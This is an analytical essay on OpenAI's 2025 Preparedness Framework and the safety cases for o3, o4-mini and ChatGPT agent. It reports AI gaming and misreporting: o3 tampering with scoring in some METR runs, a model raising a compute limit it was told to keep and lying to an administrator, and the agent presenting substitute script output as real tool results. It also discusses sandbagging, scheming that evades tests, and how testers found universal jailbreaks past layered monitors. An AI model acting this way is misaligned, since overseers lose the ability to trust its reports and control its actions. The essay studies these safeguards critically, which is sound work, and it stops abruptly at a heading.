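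In June 2025 OpenAI repeated the warning about its next models, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*. A month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology.

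## o3 and o4-mini, the first launch under the 2025 framework

OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025, seven weeks after GPT-4.5. Both are reasoning models that can browse the web, run code and edit images while working on an answer. o3 is the larger model, and an early version already powered deep research. OpenAI had replaced the 2023 framework with a second version the day before the launch, so these were the first models it rated under the new rules.

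OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the company's reasons for rewriting it. Until then, OpenAI wrote, its models had been safe to deploy because they weren't capable enough to cause severe harm even without safeguards. It expected that to change soon and wanted safeguards it could rely on. It was also releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up.

### Two thresholds in three categories

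OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. A Medium rating had indeed never blocked a launch or required a safeguard. OpenAI kept High and Critical but redefined them. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

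The framework now has three tracked categories. Their thresholds, slightly shortened, are below. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Category | A High model can | A Critical model can |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without a human |
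| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without a human, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
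| AI self-improvement | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months in which each new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The High and Critical thresholds for biology are further apart than in 2023. OpenAI removed the part of Critical that covered meaningful help for anyone, which had been hard to distinguish from High. It also removed from High the ability to help an expert develop a new kind of threat, which now counts only at Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous.

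In biology, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, so the bar does not rise as other AI models improve. For self-improvement, it chose 2024 as the baseline. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that, measured against 2021, OpenAI's models would already have been very close to High. He also thought the second test for Critical would come far too late, because by the time researchers had confirmed several months of progress at five times the old speed, they would be at least three generations past the start of the speedup.

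In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found other gaps in the framework's thresholds. The biology threshold doesn't specify how many novices a model must be able to help, so it could mean one in ten thousand or all of them. The cybersecurity threshold relies on the word "automating", but he pointed out that a model might make human hackers far more effective before it automated anything.

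A High rating has different consequences in each category:

| Category rated High | What OpenAI must have in place |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security against theft of the model; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| AI self-improvement | Security against theft of the model |

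A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Zvi found it odd that OpenAI required protection against misaligned models in only one category, although it wrote that several categories carried this risk. He also noticed that OpenAI could sell access to a model rated High for self-improvement without adding safeguards against misuse by users.

If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done for any category. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, and it announced another rewrite in August 2026.

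The 2023 rules already allowed OpenAI to release high-risk models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, because OpenAI judged a model by its score after mitigations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as a change. Zvi called it "not a functional change", though he had hoped that once OpenAI had to write its plan down, it would conclude that its safeguards weren't good enough.

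### What OpenAI moved off the main list

A risk must now meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it. It must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to prevent it once it began.

OpenAI put five other risks on a second list, which it calls research categories:

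- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging means doing deliberately badly on a safety test.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation covers a model that can copy itself, gather resources and resist being shut down.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in the code that is meant to control the model.
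- Nuclear and radiological covers help with creating those weapons.

These categories have no High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI promised to study them, develop tests and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". It also listed a possible response for each. For example, if it finds sandbagging, it may assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.

Three of the new categories come from the old one for model autonomy. OpenAI tracked self-improvement separately because a rapid speed-up in AI research could be hard to notice and impossible to reverse. It considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication too immature to track. Zvi disagreed, citing a new benchmark that suggested models could nearly replicate themselves. OpenAI moved the risk from nuclear weapons because the necessary knowledge is classified and a company can't fully study it outside a classified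 setting. Zvi accepted that change.

Persuasion is on neither list, and the row for unknown unknowns is gone.

### How the SAG reviews a launch

OpenAI also replaced the scorecard with a Capabilities Report, which it described as the old scorecard under another name, and a separate Safeguards Report, which covers protections. It had previously tested protections by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, a method it called a "flawed approach" in the framework's change log. GPT-4.5's score of 0% on dangerous biology questions had shown that such a test mostly measures whether a model refuses, not how hard its refusals are to get past.

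A review starts with automated tests, called scalable evaluations, which OpenAI runs on every covered model before deployment. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff compile a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that affects how to read them, then send the report to the SAG.

The SAG may conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by an outside organization. The SAG bases its conclusion only partly on the scores, because the framework calls for a "holistic judgment", and it also considers, for example, how sound the tests were.

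If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. This should list the ways in which the deployment could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, the risk that remains and any notable limits of the information. The SAG then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It has to consider four things:

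1. how capable the model is;
2. what severe harm could follow, according to OpenAI's threat model;
3. how well the safeguards work;
4. how much risk already exists because other companies have released similar models.

The framework gives examples of arguments that could satisfy the group. OpenAI might address the risk from malicious users by showing that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitors will catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It might address the risk from a misaligned model by showing that the model can't act alone, has good values, follows instructions, would be stopped by overseers, or lacks the means to do damage. One argument can be enough for each route to harm.

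OpenAI did not specify how strong the evidence must be. Stein-Perlman objected that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" therefore adds very little, since any safety policy aims to reduce risk sufficiently. He was most worried about misalignment. OpenAI listed behavioral tests and the record of past models as possible evidence of good values, but a scheming model could behave well in every test and take a catastrophic action only rarely after release. Still, he thought the new structure was clearly better than the old one, which had a single sentence on alignment.

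After weighing the reports, the SAG can:

- recommend deployment;
- ask for more testing of the safeguards;
- find the safeguards insufficient and suggest stronger ones or a different kind of release.

The Safety Advisory Group must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". None of its options is to recommend cancelling a launch outright, though the third amounts to rejecting the plan as it stands.

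All recommendations go to OpenAI Leadership, which accepts or rejects them, decides whether to launch and takes on any remaining risk on the company's behalf. As in 2023, Leadership appoints the SAG's chair and members and can make decisions without the group, and the board can reverse Leadership's decisions. SAG members serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information.

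OpenAI did not name the SAG's members in the framework. On the day it came out, the newsletter Obsolete reported that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months. OpenAI had recently put "all governance" under the SAG and spread the preparedness work over several teams, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of Preparedness weeks earlier. A spokesperson said Agarwal's work included "all of the evaluation calls" about which mitigations were necessary, which gives the chair more influence in practice than the word "advisory" suggests.

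For major deployments, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each tracked category and its reasoning for the deployment decision. For models beyond High, it also promised to describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarize any of this, and it did not promise to publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside checks. In 2023 it promised independent audits of its scorecard evaluations. The 2025 framework promises third-party testing only if OpenAI decides that a launch warrants it and a suitable tester is available. Stein-Perlman called this "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

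The framework's effect also depends on which models OpenAI considers covered. It applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, powerful agents it uses only internally, and major changes such as releasing a model's weights. The SAG decides unclear cases. The day before publishing the framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI had also said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but had published a card for it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

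### The evidence that o3 and o4-mini were below High

In the system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the SAG had reviewed the results and "determined" that neither model reached High in any of the three categories. In earlier cards, OpenAI had variously described the group's role as recommending, classifying and determining. "Determined" fits the new framework, in which the SAG judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and Leadership decides whether to launch it. OpenAI did not say in the card who approved the release.

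OpenAI found that the models, like o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also repeated its February warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, deep research had scored 28%, well below the median of 42% for the 19 scientists in OpenAI's comparison group. A version of o3 with web access and no training to refuse beat that median, though no version reached the scientists' consensus score of 54%. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, o3 and o4-mini did better than four out of five experts but fell short of the expert consensus of 80%.

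One expert-level result on a written test doesn't show that a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. But OpenAI published neither an indicative threshold for any of these tests nor a study of novices using o3. Readers can tell that the models were near some threshold, but not where OpenAI had set it.

The hacking results improved more sharply:

| Test | o3 | o4-mini | Earlier model |
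|---|---|---|---|
| College-level hacking challenges, 12 attempts each | 68% | 55% | 55% (deep research) |
| Professional hacking challenges, 12 attempts each | 59% | 41% | 47% (deep research) |
| PaperBench: reproducing published AI research | 18% | 24% | 23% (o1) |

OpenAI wrote that the models had not succeeded "sufficiently" on the professional challenges, but did not say what would have been sufficient. It had better evidence from a new test, the Cyber Range, in which a model must break into a simulated network from start to finish. In one scenario, which imitated a small online shop, the model started on one computer and had to find an unprotected server, take an administrator's password from it, use the password to take control of the shop's website, and steal data from cloud storage. A second, deliberately easier scenario had only two computers.

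OpenAI ran each scenario with no help, with a rough plan of attack, and with part of the solution already written as code. o3 and o4-mini completed both scenarios fairly reliably when given the code, but no model completed either without it. Two scenarios are a small sample, but failing the easy one even with a plan is good evidence that the models could not yet automate whole operations against defended targets. Pattern Labs, a security firm, similarly concluded from its own tests that o3 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In those tests, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

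OpenAI based its self-improvement assessment on the difference between the models' performance on short, well-defined tasks and on open-ended research. Both models got nearly perfect scores on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews, and a version of o3 without refusals fixed 71% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. o3 reproduced 44% of a set of code changes made by OpenAI's engineers, and o4-mini reproduced 39%. But both models did badly on PaperBench, where a model has to recreate a research paper's experiments from scratch.

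These tests fit the High threshold poorly. OpenAI defined High by how much a model helps its researchers, but all five tests in the card measured what a model can do alone. As Zvi pointed out, a model could help as much as a good assistant without being able to do the assistant's job. OpenAI was well placed to measure how much faster its researchers worked with o3, but the card doesn't report this.

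Some of the most troubling results concern the research categories. METR, which had access to earlier versions of the models for 15 days, detected cheating in about 1% of o3's attempts. In 5 of 24 runs of a task to make a program faster, o3 tampered with the scoring instead. METR did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it warned that tests on a finished model can give only limited assurance and that it might not have detected deliberate sandbagging.

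Apollo Research gave a model 100 credits of computing power and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then lied about it to an administrator. Apollo thought catastrophic harm from scheming was unlikely. OpenAI reported these findings in a separate section on outside assessments. OpenAI raised the possibility of sandbagging in that section, but did not mention that sandbagging and undermining safeguards are research categories in its own framework, or say whether the SAG had considered them.

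Because neither model was rated High, the framework did not require a Safeguards Report. OpenAI had still added a monitor, a second AI model that checks conversations for biological and chemical risks and can block answers. Testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous answers and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the monitor blocked 305 of them, or 98.7%. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation did not account for attackers who change tactics after being blocked, and said it relied on human monitoring for those cases. It was sensible to try the monitor before it became mandatory, but the card does not say whether the SAG considered it good enough.

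OpenAI later published a web copy of the card with an impossible publication date of March 1, 2024. That copy has an extra section on the models' chains of thought, which OpenAI added on April 24, eight days after the launch.

### What a reader learns from "below High"

Under the old rules, o3 would almost certainly have been rated Medium for cybersecurity, since deep research was rated Medium and o3 beat it on the hacking challenges. o4-mini's rating is less clear, because it tied with deep research on the college-level challenges and did slightly worse on the professional ones. The new rating doesn't show this difference, or even much larger ones. GPT-4o solved none of the college-level challenges in 2024 and o3 solved 68%, yet both are below High.

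In 2023, OpenAI had defended its four levels by saying that tracking gradations of risk would help it "get in front of escalating threats". The old table let outsiders track those gradations too. When OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy in January 2025, they could see that the rating had changed since o1. Zvi regretted losing the chart and the scale, which had let him compare models and ask how dangerous Medium was.

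But Medium had already become too broad to be of much use. In biology it covered every leading model from o1-preview to GPT-4.5, and readers could not tell from it how close any of them was to High. The "cusp" warning was more informative on that point than another Medium would have been. OpenAI offered no comparable statement for cybersecurity or self-improvement, so readers have to work out the trend from individual test scores. Ideally, OpenAI would have published each indicative threshold next to the model's score, which it had not done under either system.

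### Persuasion, rivals and fine-tuning

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the risk did not meet its criteria for severe harm and because many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also pointed to its support for state laws on labeling the origin of AI-made content.

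Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored people for whom persuasion could be especially dangerous, such as children and those under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power" of language models. An anonymous safety researcher thought it was reasonable to handle propaganda through terms of service. Stein-Perlman also thought the removal was right, although he was somewhat worried about models that manipulate and deceive.

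Zvi, who had the most specific objection, guessed that persuasion had not met the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion because people can usually correct a false belief later. He argued that a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince people that nothing needed correcting. His argument concerns models far more persuasive than any OpenAI had tested, and the company's tests were weak, but these are reasons to do more research. OpenAI had just created a list for risks it couldn't yet measure, and it did not separately explain why it left persuasion off that list too.

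The clause on rivals drew harsher comments. OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that the rival would already have raised the risk to the world, limiting what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took this as a sign that none of OpenAI's safety promises was "carved in stone". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said a race to the bottom was speeding up.

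OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are. Stein-Perlman thought the section good on balance, though he did not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger. Zvi liked the public announcement but wanted OpenAI to name the other company and have a trusted third party compare the two.

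Outsiders can check the announcement more easily than the other conditions, but OpenAI may be able to avoid making one. The SAG already considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much that affected the result. A rival's careless release could therefore lower the standard in an ordinary review without OpenAI invoking the clause.

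In 2023 OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had trained for a particular kind of misuse. In 2025 it promised instead to test a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of what it might do if it were going to release a model's weights. The reasoning is that tests should match what an attacker could do, and someone who can only send messages to a model can't retrain it. Letting customers fine-tune a model is also a change that can require a new review.

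Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". "Quietly" is fair, because the change log presents the new text as more detail on testing methods and does not mention the dropped promise on testing fine-tuned models. The practical loss is smaller, because there was little evidence that OpenAI had kept that promise. For o3, the only custom training OpenAI described was to remove refusals. Anyone who stole the weights could train the model further, and so could a customer if OpenAI later offered fine-tuning without testing for it. One commenter on Adler's earlier post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, had worked on the first tests of this kind in 2022. He recalled warning at the time that they would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning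 never became an important part of them.

### Does the framework guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made the broadest criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for its users. In its terms, a fence discourages trespassers, while a high wall refuses them. Coggins and colleagues sorted the framework's clauses by whether each one allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action by Leadership, the SAG or the board's committee. They also compared the framework's risk categories with a list of 24 types of AI risk compiled at MIT.

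They concluded that the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and requires it for none, encourages OpenAI to deploy models with Medium capabilities, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones, even against the SAG's advice.

The first conclusion is partly a matter of definition. Coggins and colleagues reasoned that the framework can't demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary policy could guarantee anything. The framework is also narrow by design, and OpenAI reports tests for other problems, such as bias and false statements, elsewhere in its system cards. The second conclusion rests on the removal of the word "medium", but the 2023 rules also allowed models rated Medium.

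The third conclusion is the most important, and the text supports it. Leadership may reject any recommendation or act without one. Zvi put it more bluntly, writing "It's Sam Altman's call." The only check above leadership is the board, which may step in but doesn't have to.

Coggins and colleagues made one error about that check, writing that Altman co-led the board's Safety and Security Committee. He did in May 2024, but that September OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent under a new chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman was no longer a member. Fortune (2025) later described the committee as a four-person panel that can halt a release it considers unsafe. This check therefore doesn't depend on the chief executive's consent, although outsiders can't easily tell how the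 committee uses it. OpenAI said in its 2024 update that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, but didn't mention the committee in the card for o3 and o4-mini.

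## ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and the High rating in biology

In June 2025, two months after launching o3, OpenAI said it expected a coming model to reach High in biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought some of o3's successors would reach that rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). On July 17, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which is related to o3 and can operate websites as a person would, run code and read files from services such as Google Drive. It treated the agent as High in the biological and chemical category. In August it did the same for GPT-5, its new flagship model.

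Until then, OpenAI had called its models safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. Its case for releasing ChatGPT agent depended on safeguards instead. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in his review, *ChatGPT Agent*, that the safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time. The new framework required a Safeguards Report for such a launch, and OpenAI published its first summary of one in the agent's system card.

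### A rating without a finding

"Treated as High" means that OpenAI applies the safeguards its framework requires for a High model without having concluded that the model meets the High threshold. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it had chosen to be cautious.

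Fortune (2025) reported that the classification meant the model could give novices meaningful help. That is the definition of High, but OpenAI had not concluded that the model could do this.

The framework lists responses the SAG can make to a Capabilities Report, and treating a model as High is not one of them. The list is not exhaustive, though, and OpenAI had also promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision.

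OpenAI justified the High rating in biology by arguing that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High and the agent was a little better. It reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together push a model past the threshold. This is a good argument, because a company that only compares each model with its predecessor may never notice that its models have crossed a threshold. It also meant that the agent's test results didn't need to show a jump, and on most tests they didn't. OpenAI judged the agent to be below High in cybersecurity and self-improvement, where it performed about as well as o3.

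### The biology evidence

OpenAI ran four written tests. It gave most exact scores only in charts, but stated the human baselines and described how the agent compared with them.

| Test | People | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% (average) | Above the average, but no higher than earlier models |
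| ProtocolQA, 108 questions answered in the model's own words | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | Highest of the models compared, but below both |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two |

In July, OpenAI also corrected an earlier result. It had reported in April that a version of o3 with web access scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median scientist. After OpenAI made a further effort to remove answers the model could have found online, o3's score fell below the median. The test result was therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI's models were near High than it had seemed in April.

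The stronger evidence came from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization that builds tests for AI models. Eight of its staff tried a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required gathering and comparing many sources. They considered some of these abilities new and particularly useful to an attacker.

SecureBio's clearest result comes from ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biased the comparison against o3. But it picked 15 virology questions the same way, and the agent failed those too. The agent's advantage on the literature questions therefore probably reflects better searching, although ten questions is a very small sample. SecureBio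 learned little from two other sets of questions, because the product apparently changed during testing and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning.

Practical tasks gave a similarly uneven picture:

- The agent wrote code to design DNA fragments almost perfectly.
- It partly completed a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen by evading a control, and got past an error that had stopped earlier models.
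- It could not install a protein design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results.

OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent without its safeguards. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to an expert on questions of knowledge but was less reliable at carrying out tasks itself. The experts thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students and researchers from other fields.

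They were less worried about true beginners. An undergraduate with some biology would still need laboratory skills and judgment, and the agent made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. They saw the real danger in a resourceful novice who kept trying. In a separate exercise, relevant to the Critical threshold, experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, found that the agent did not significantly help them design new threats.

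The findings about undergraduates are the most relevant to the High rating, since OpenAI's definition of novices includes such students. These findings are the opinions of seven people who spent a few hours with the model, and some support a High rating while others count against it. Nobody gave the unprotected agent to novices and watched them work in a laboratory, so "no definitive evidence" fairly describes what OpenAI had.

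### The threat model

OpenAI built its safeguards around two ways someone could use the agent to cause severe harm. In the first, which the High threshold covers, a novice acquires or makes a known biological threat and uses it. In the second, an expert gets help to create, modify and use a known threat. The threshold doesn't cover the second case, but outside experts had raised it, and OpenAI said it took steps against it before launch.

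With those experts, the company mapped how an attacker might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus and listed dozens of techniques involved. It then looked for critical steps. A step is critical if failing at it would stop an attacker or slow them greatly, if several kinds of attacker would need it, and if AI could be central to completing it.

OpenAI concluded from this exercise that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months, and this conclusion supports much of the later argument. If it is right, the safeguards need not stop every dangerous answer, because the company has time to notice the attacker. OpenAI acknowledged that its analysis depended on assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) had called the assumptions behind its capability tests "hard-to-test".

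The threat model also gave OpenAI a way to sort biological content:

- Weaponization covers help with almost no legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders.
- High-risk dual use covers practical help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. Vaccine researchers may need this too.
- Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

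### Refusals and the two-stage monitor

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for weaponization and never to give detailed, practical help on dual-use topics. A researcher asking about a virus should get a general answer that is too vague to follow in a lab.

Because this training sometimes fails, two other models monitor every conversation. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which category of the list it belongs to and whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer, and can block any of them.

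OpenAI published how often each layer worked. For the two monitoring models the figure is recall, the share of relevant content that they catch.

| Layer | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Hard prompts from testers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% safe (o4-mini: 77.9%) |
| Refusal training | Risky prompts resembling real use | 96.9% safe (o4-mini: 90.5%) |
| Topic classifier | Content resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% recall |
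| Reasoning monitor | Past failures and borderline cases | 83.8% recall |

The reasoning monitor's high recall came with false alarms, and on the hard test set only 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes block harmless work.

The 83.8% is lower than the 98.7% that OpenAI reported for o3's monitor in April, but the tests were different. The April figure came from a simulation on conversations that human testers had flagged, while the new test deliberately included jailbreaks (prompts or methods that get a model past its safeguards) that an earlier monitor had missed. Heidecke had said in June that even 99% would not be enough when assessing new models and that OpenAI needed "near perfection", according to Dataconomy. No single layer came near that on hard cases, so the argument depends on combining layers.

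A rough estimate of the layers' combined effect assumes that they fail independently. Of 1,000 hard prompts, about 121 would get an unsafe answer from the model. The topic classifier would pass about 116 of these to the reasoning monitor, which would catch about 97. About 24 of the 121 unsafe answers would therefore get through, or 2.4% of the original prompts. OpenAI didn't publish such a figure, and this one is unreliable because the layers faced different tests and may not fail independently. A trick that works on the model may also work on the monitor, and an attacker can reuse a trick that works. OpenAI therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any forbidden question.

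### Bans, trusted access and stolen models

If the first layers fail, OpenAI relies on finding and banning users who seek help with biological weapons. Automated systems and human reviewers scan conversations, and in extreme cases the company may report users to the police. In a trial, OpenAI ran two days of its testers' traffic through this process, which queued all the active testers for human review and banned them.

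That is encouraging, but the testers didn't spend months trying to pass as ordinary users. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Stein-Perlman doubted that bans would be effective because an attacker could open several accounts. OpenAI said it had measures against this. Its framework suggests testing how many accounts a tester can create without detection, but the card includes no result from such a test.

A separate team fixes jailbreaks as it learns of them from social media, live traffic and a bug bounty program that pays selected researchers to find universal ones.

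OpenAI was also building a trusted access program that would give vetted customers in areas such as biodefense detailed answers on dual-use topics. The agent would still refuse to help them with weaponization. OpenAI listed the program among the remaining risks because the company would depend on those customers' own security. The program was not one of the protections for the July launch.

The last layer of safeguards protects the model itself from theft, since the others would not work against someone who stole it. The framework requires specific security practices at High, including strict limits on staff access, constant monitoring and independent audits. In the card, OpenAI described its security in general terms and did not say outright that it met this standard.

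Stein-Perlman complained about this in July and again after GPT-5's release, when he compared four developers. RAND, a research organization, grades the protection of AI models from SL1 to SL5. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. He thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time because of the danger of theft by criminals. OpenAI published too little for outsiders to make a better estimate.

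### How outside testers attacked the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the biological safeguards most deeply, starting in May with o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI fixed all seven but had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing when it published the card. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* called this the first case its author knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer.

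The work continued until GPT-5 came out in August. By then the institute had sent more than a dozen detailed reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In response, OpenAI retrained parts of its classifiers, corrected errors in how it enforced its rules, and closed routes that let harmful content through unchecked. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also had early access and tested the biological safeguards. Separately, it found an attack that took over the released agent's computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day.

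OpenAI reported that UK AISI judged the full system to have become substantially stronger. Late in the process, the institute's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off many alarms while developing one. They also had advantages that a real attacker would lack, including access to the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it would probably detect and ban anyone who tried the same thing. This is evidence that attacks had become difficult and likely to set off alarms, though they were still possible. Because OpenAI had switched off bans during the testing, the institute's work didn't show whether OpenAI would ban an attacker in time.

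Other testers reached similar conclusions about the agent. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, tested it for 40 hours and found three weaknesses, each of which defeated some but not all layers of its safeguards. It warned that the monitoring of the agent's reasoning and tool use could be a single point of failure, but found the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested. Sixteen testers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded internal risk thresholds that OpenAI did not publish. In each case, OpenAI fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was permissible.

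### From test results to "sufficient"

In the Safeguards Report summary, OpenAI claimed that users can't cause severe harm by the routes in the threat model, and that if the model does help someone, OpenAI will catch them before they can do severe damage. It also claimed that the security measures make it less likely that anyone steals an unprotected version of the model.

The first claim is stronger than the evidence, and OpenAI qualified it later in the summary by admitting that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It gave three reasons for considering this risk sufficiently minimized:

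1. Such jailbreaks are hard to find.
2. People who look for them may lose their accounts.
3. OpenAI expects to find out about publicly discovered jailbreaks and fix them.

The tests support the first reason fairly well. The second holds only if attackers need weeks or months. The third covers jailbreaks that people talk about, but someone planning an attack would have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret. OpenAI would then depend on detecting the attempt in its own traffic.

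Even if all three hold, "sufficient" can't be calculated from them. OpenAI set no maximum acceptable risk, so the SAG had to judge whether the remaining risk was small enough. Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that OpenAI and Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, but not a complete and valid case for safety. In his July review, he said the weakest part of OpenAI's argument was the assumption that users won't be able to jailbreak the system persistently.

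OpenAI was also too generous in how it used one study. To test whether the protected agent would help novices, it hired contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. Participants had at least a day to get used to the agent, then took two one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents. They had search engines and other ordinary resources for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other.

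| Quiz topic | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations, and concluded that the agent had no such effect on the scores. The data support that conclusion but don't rule out a smaller benefit. But elsewhere in the summary, OpenAI cited the study as showing that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", and used it to dismiss the danger of someone collecting harmless-looking answers over many sessions. A one-hour quiz is a poor test of that danger, particularly because OpenAI's threat model involves attackers working for weeks or months.

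The summary doesn't mention misalignment. Under the framework, a High rating in any category may also call for a safeguards report on misalignment if the model can carry out long tasks without human direction. OpenAI didn't say whether it had considered such a report for ChatGPT agent, which is designed to act for its user.

### What the SAG concluded

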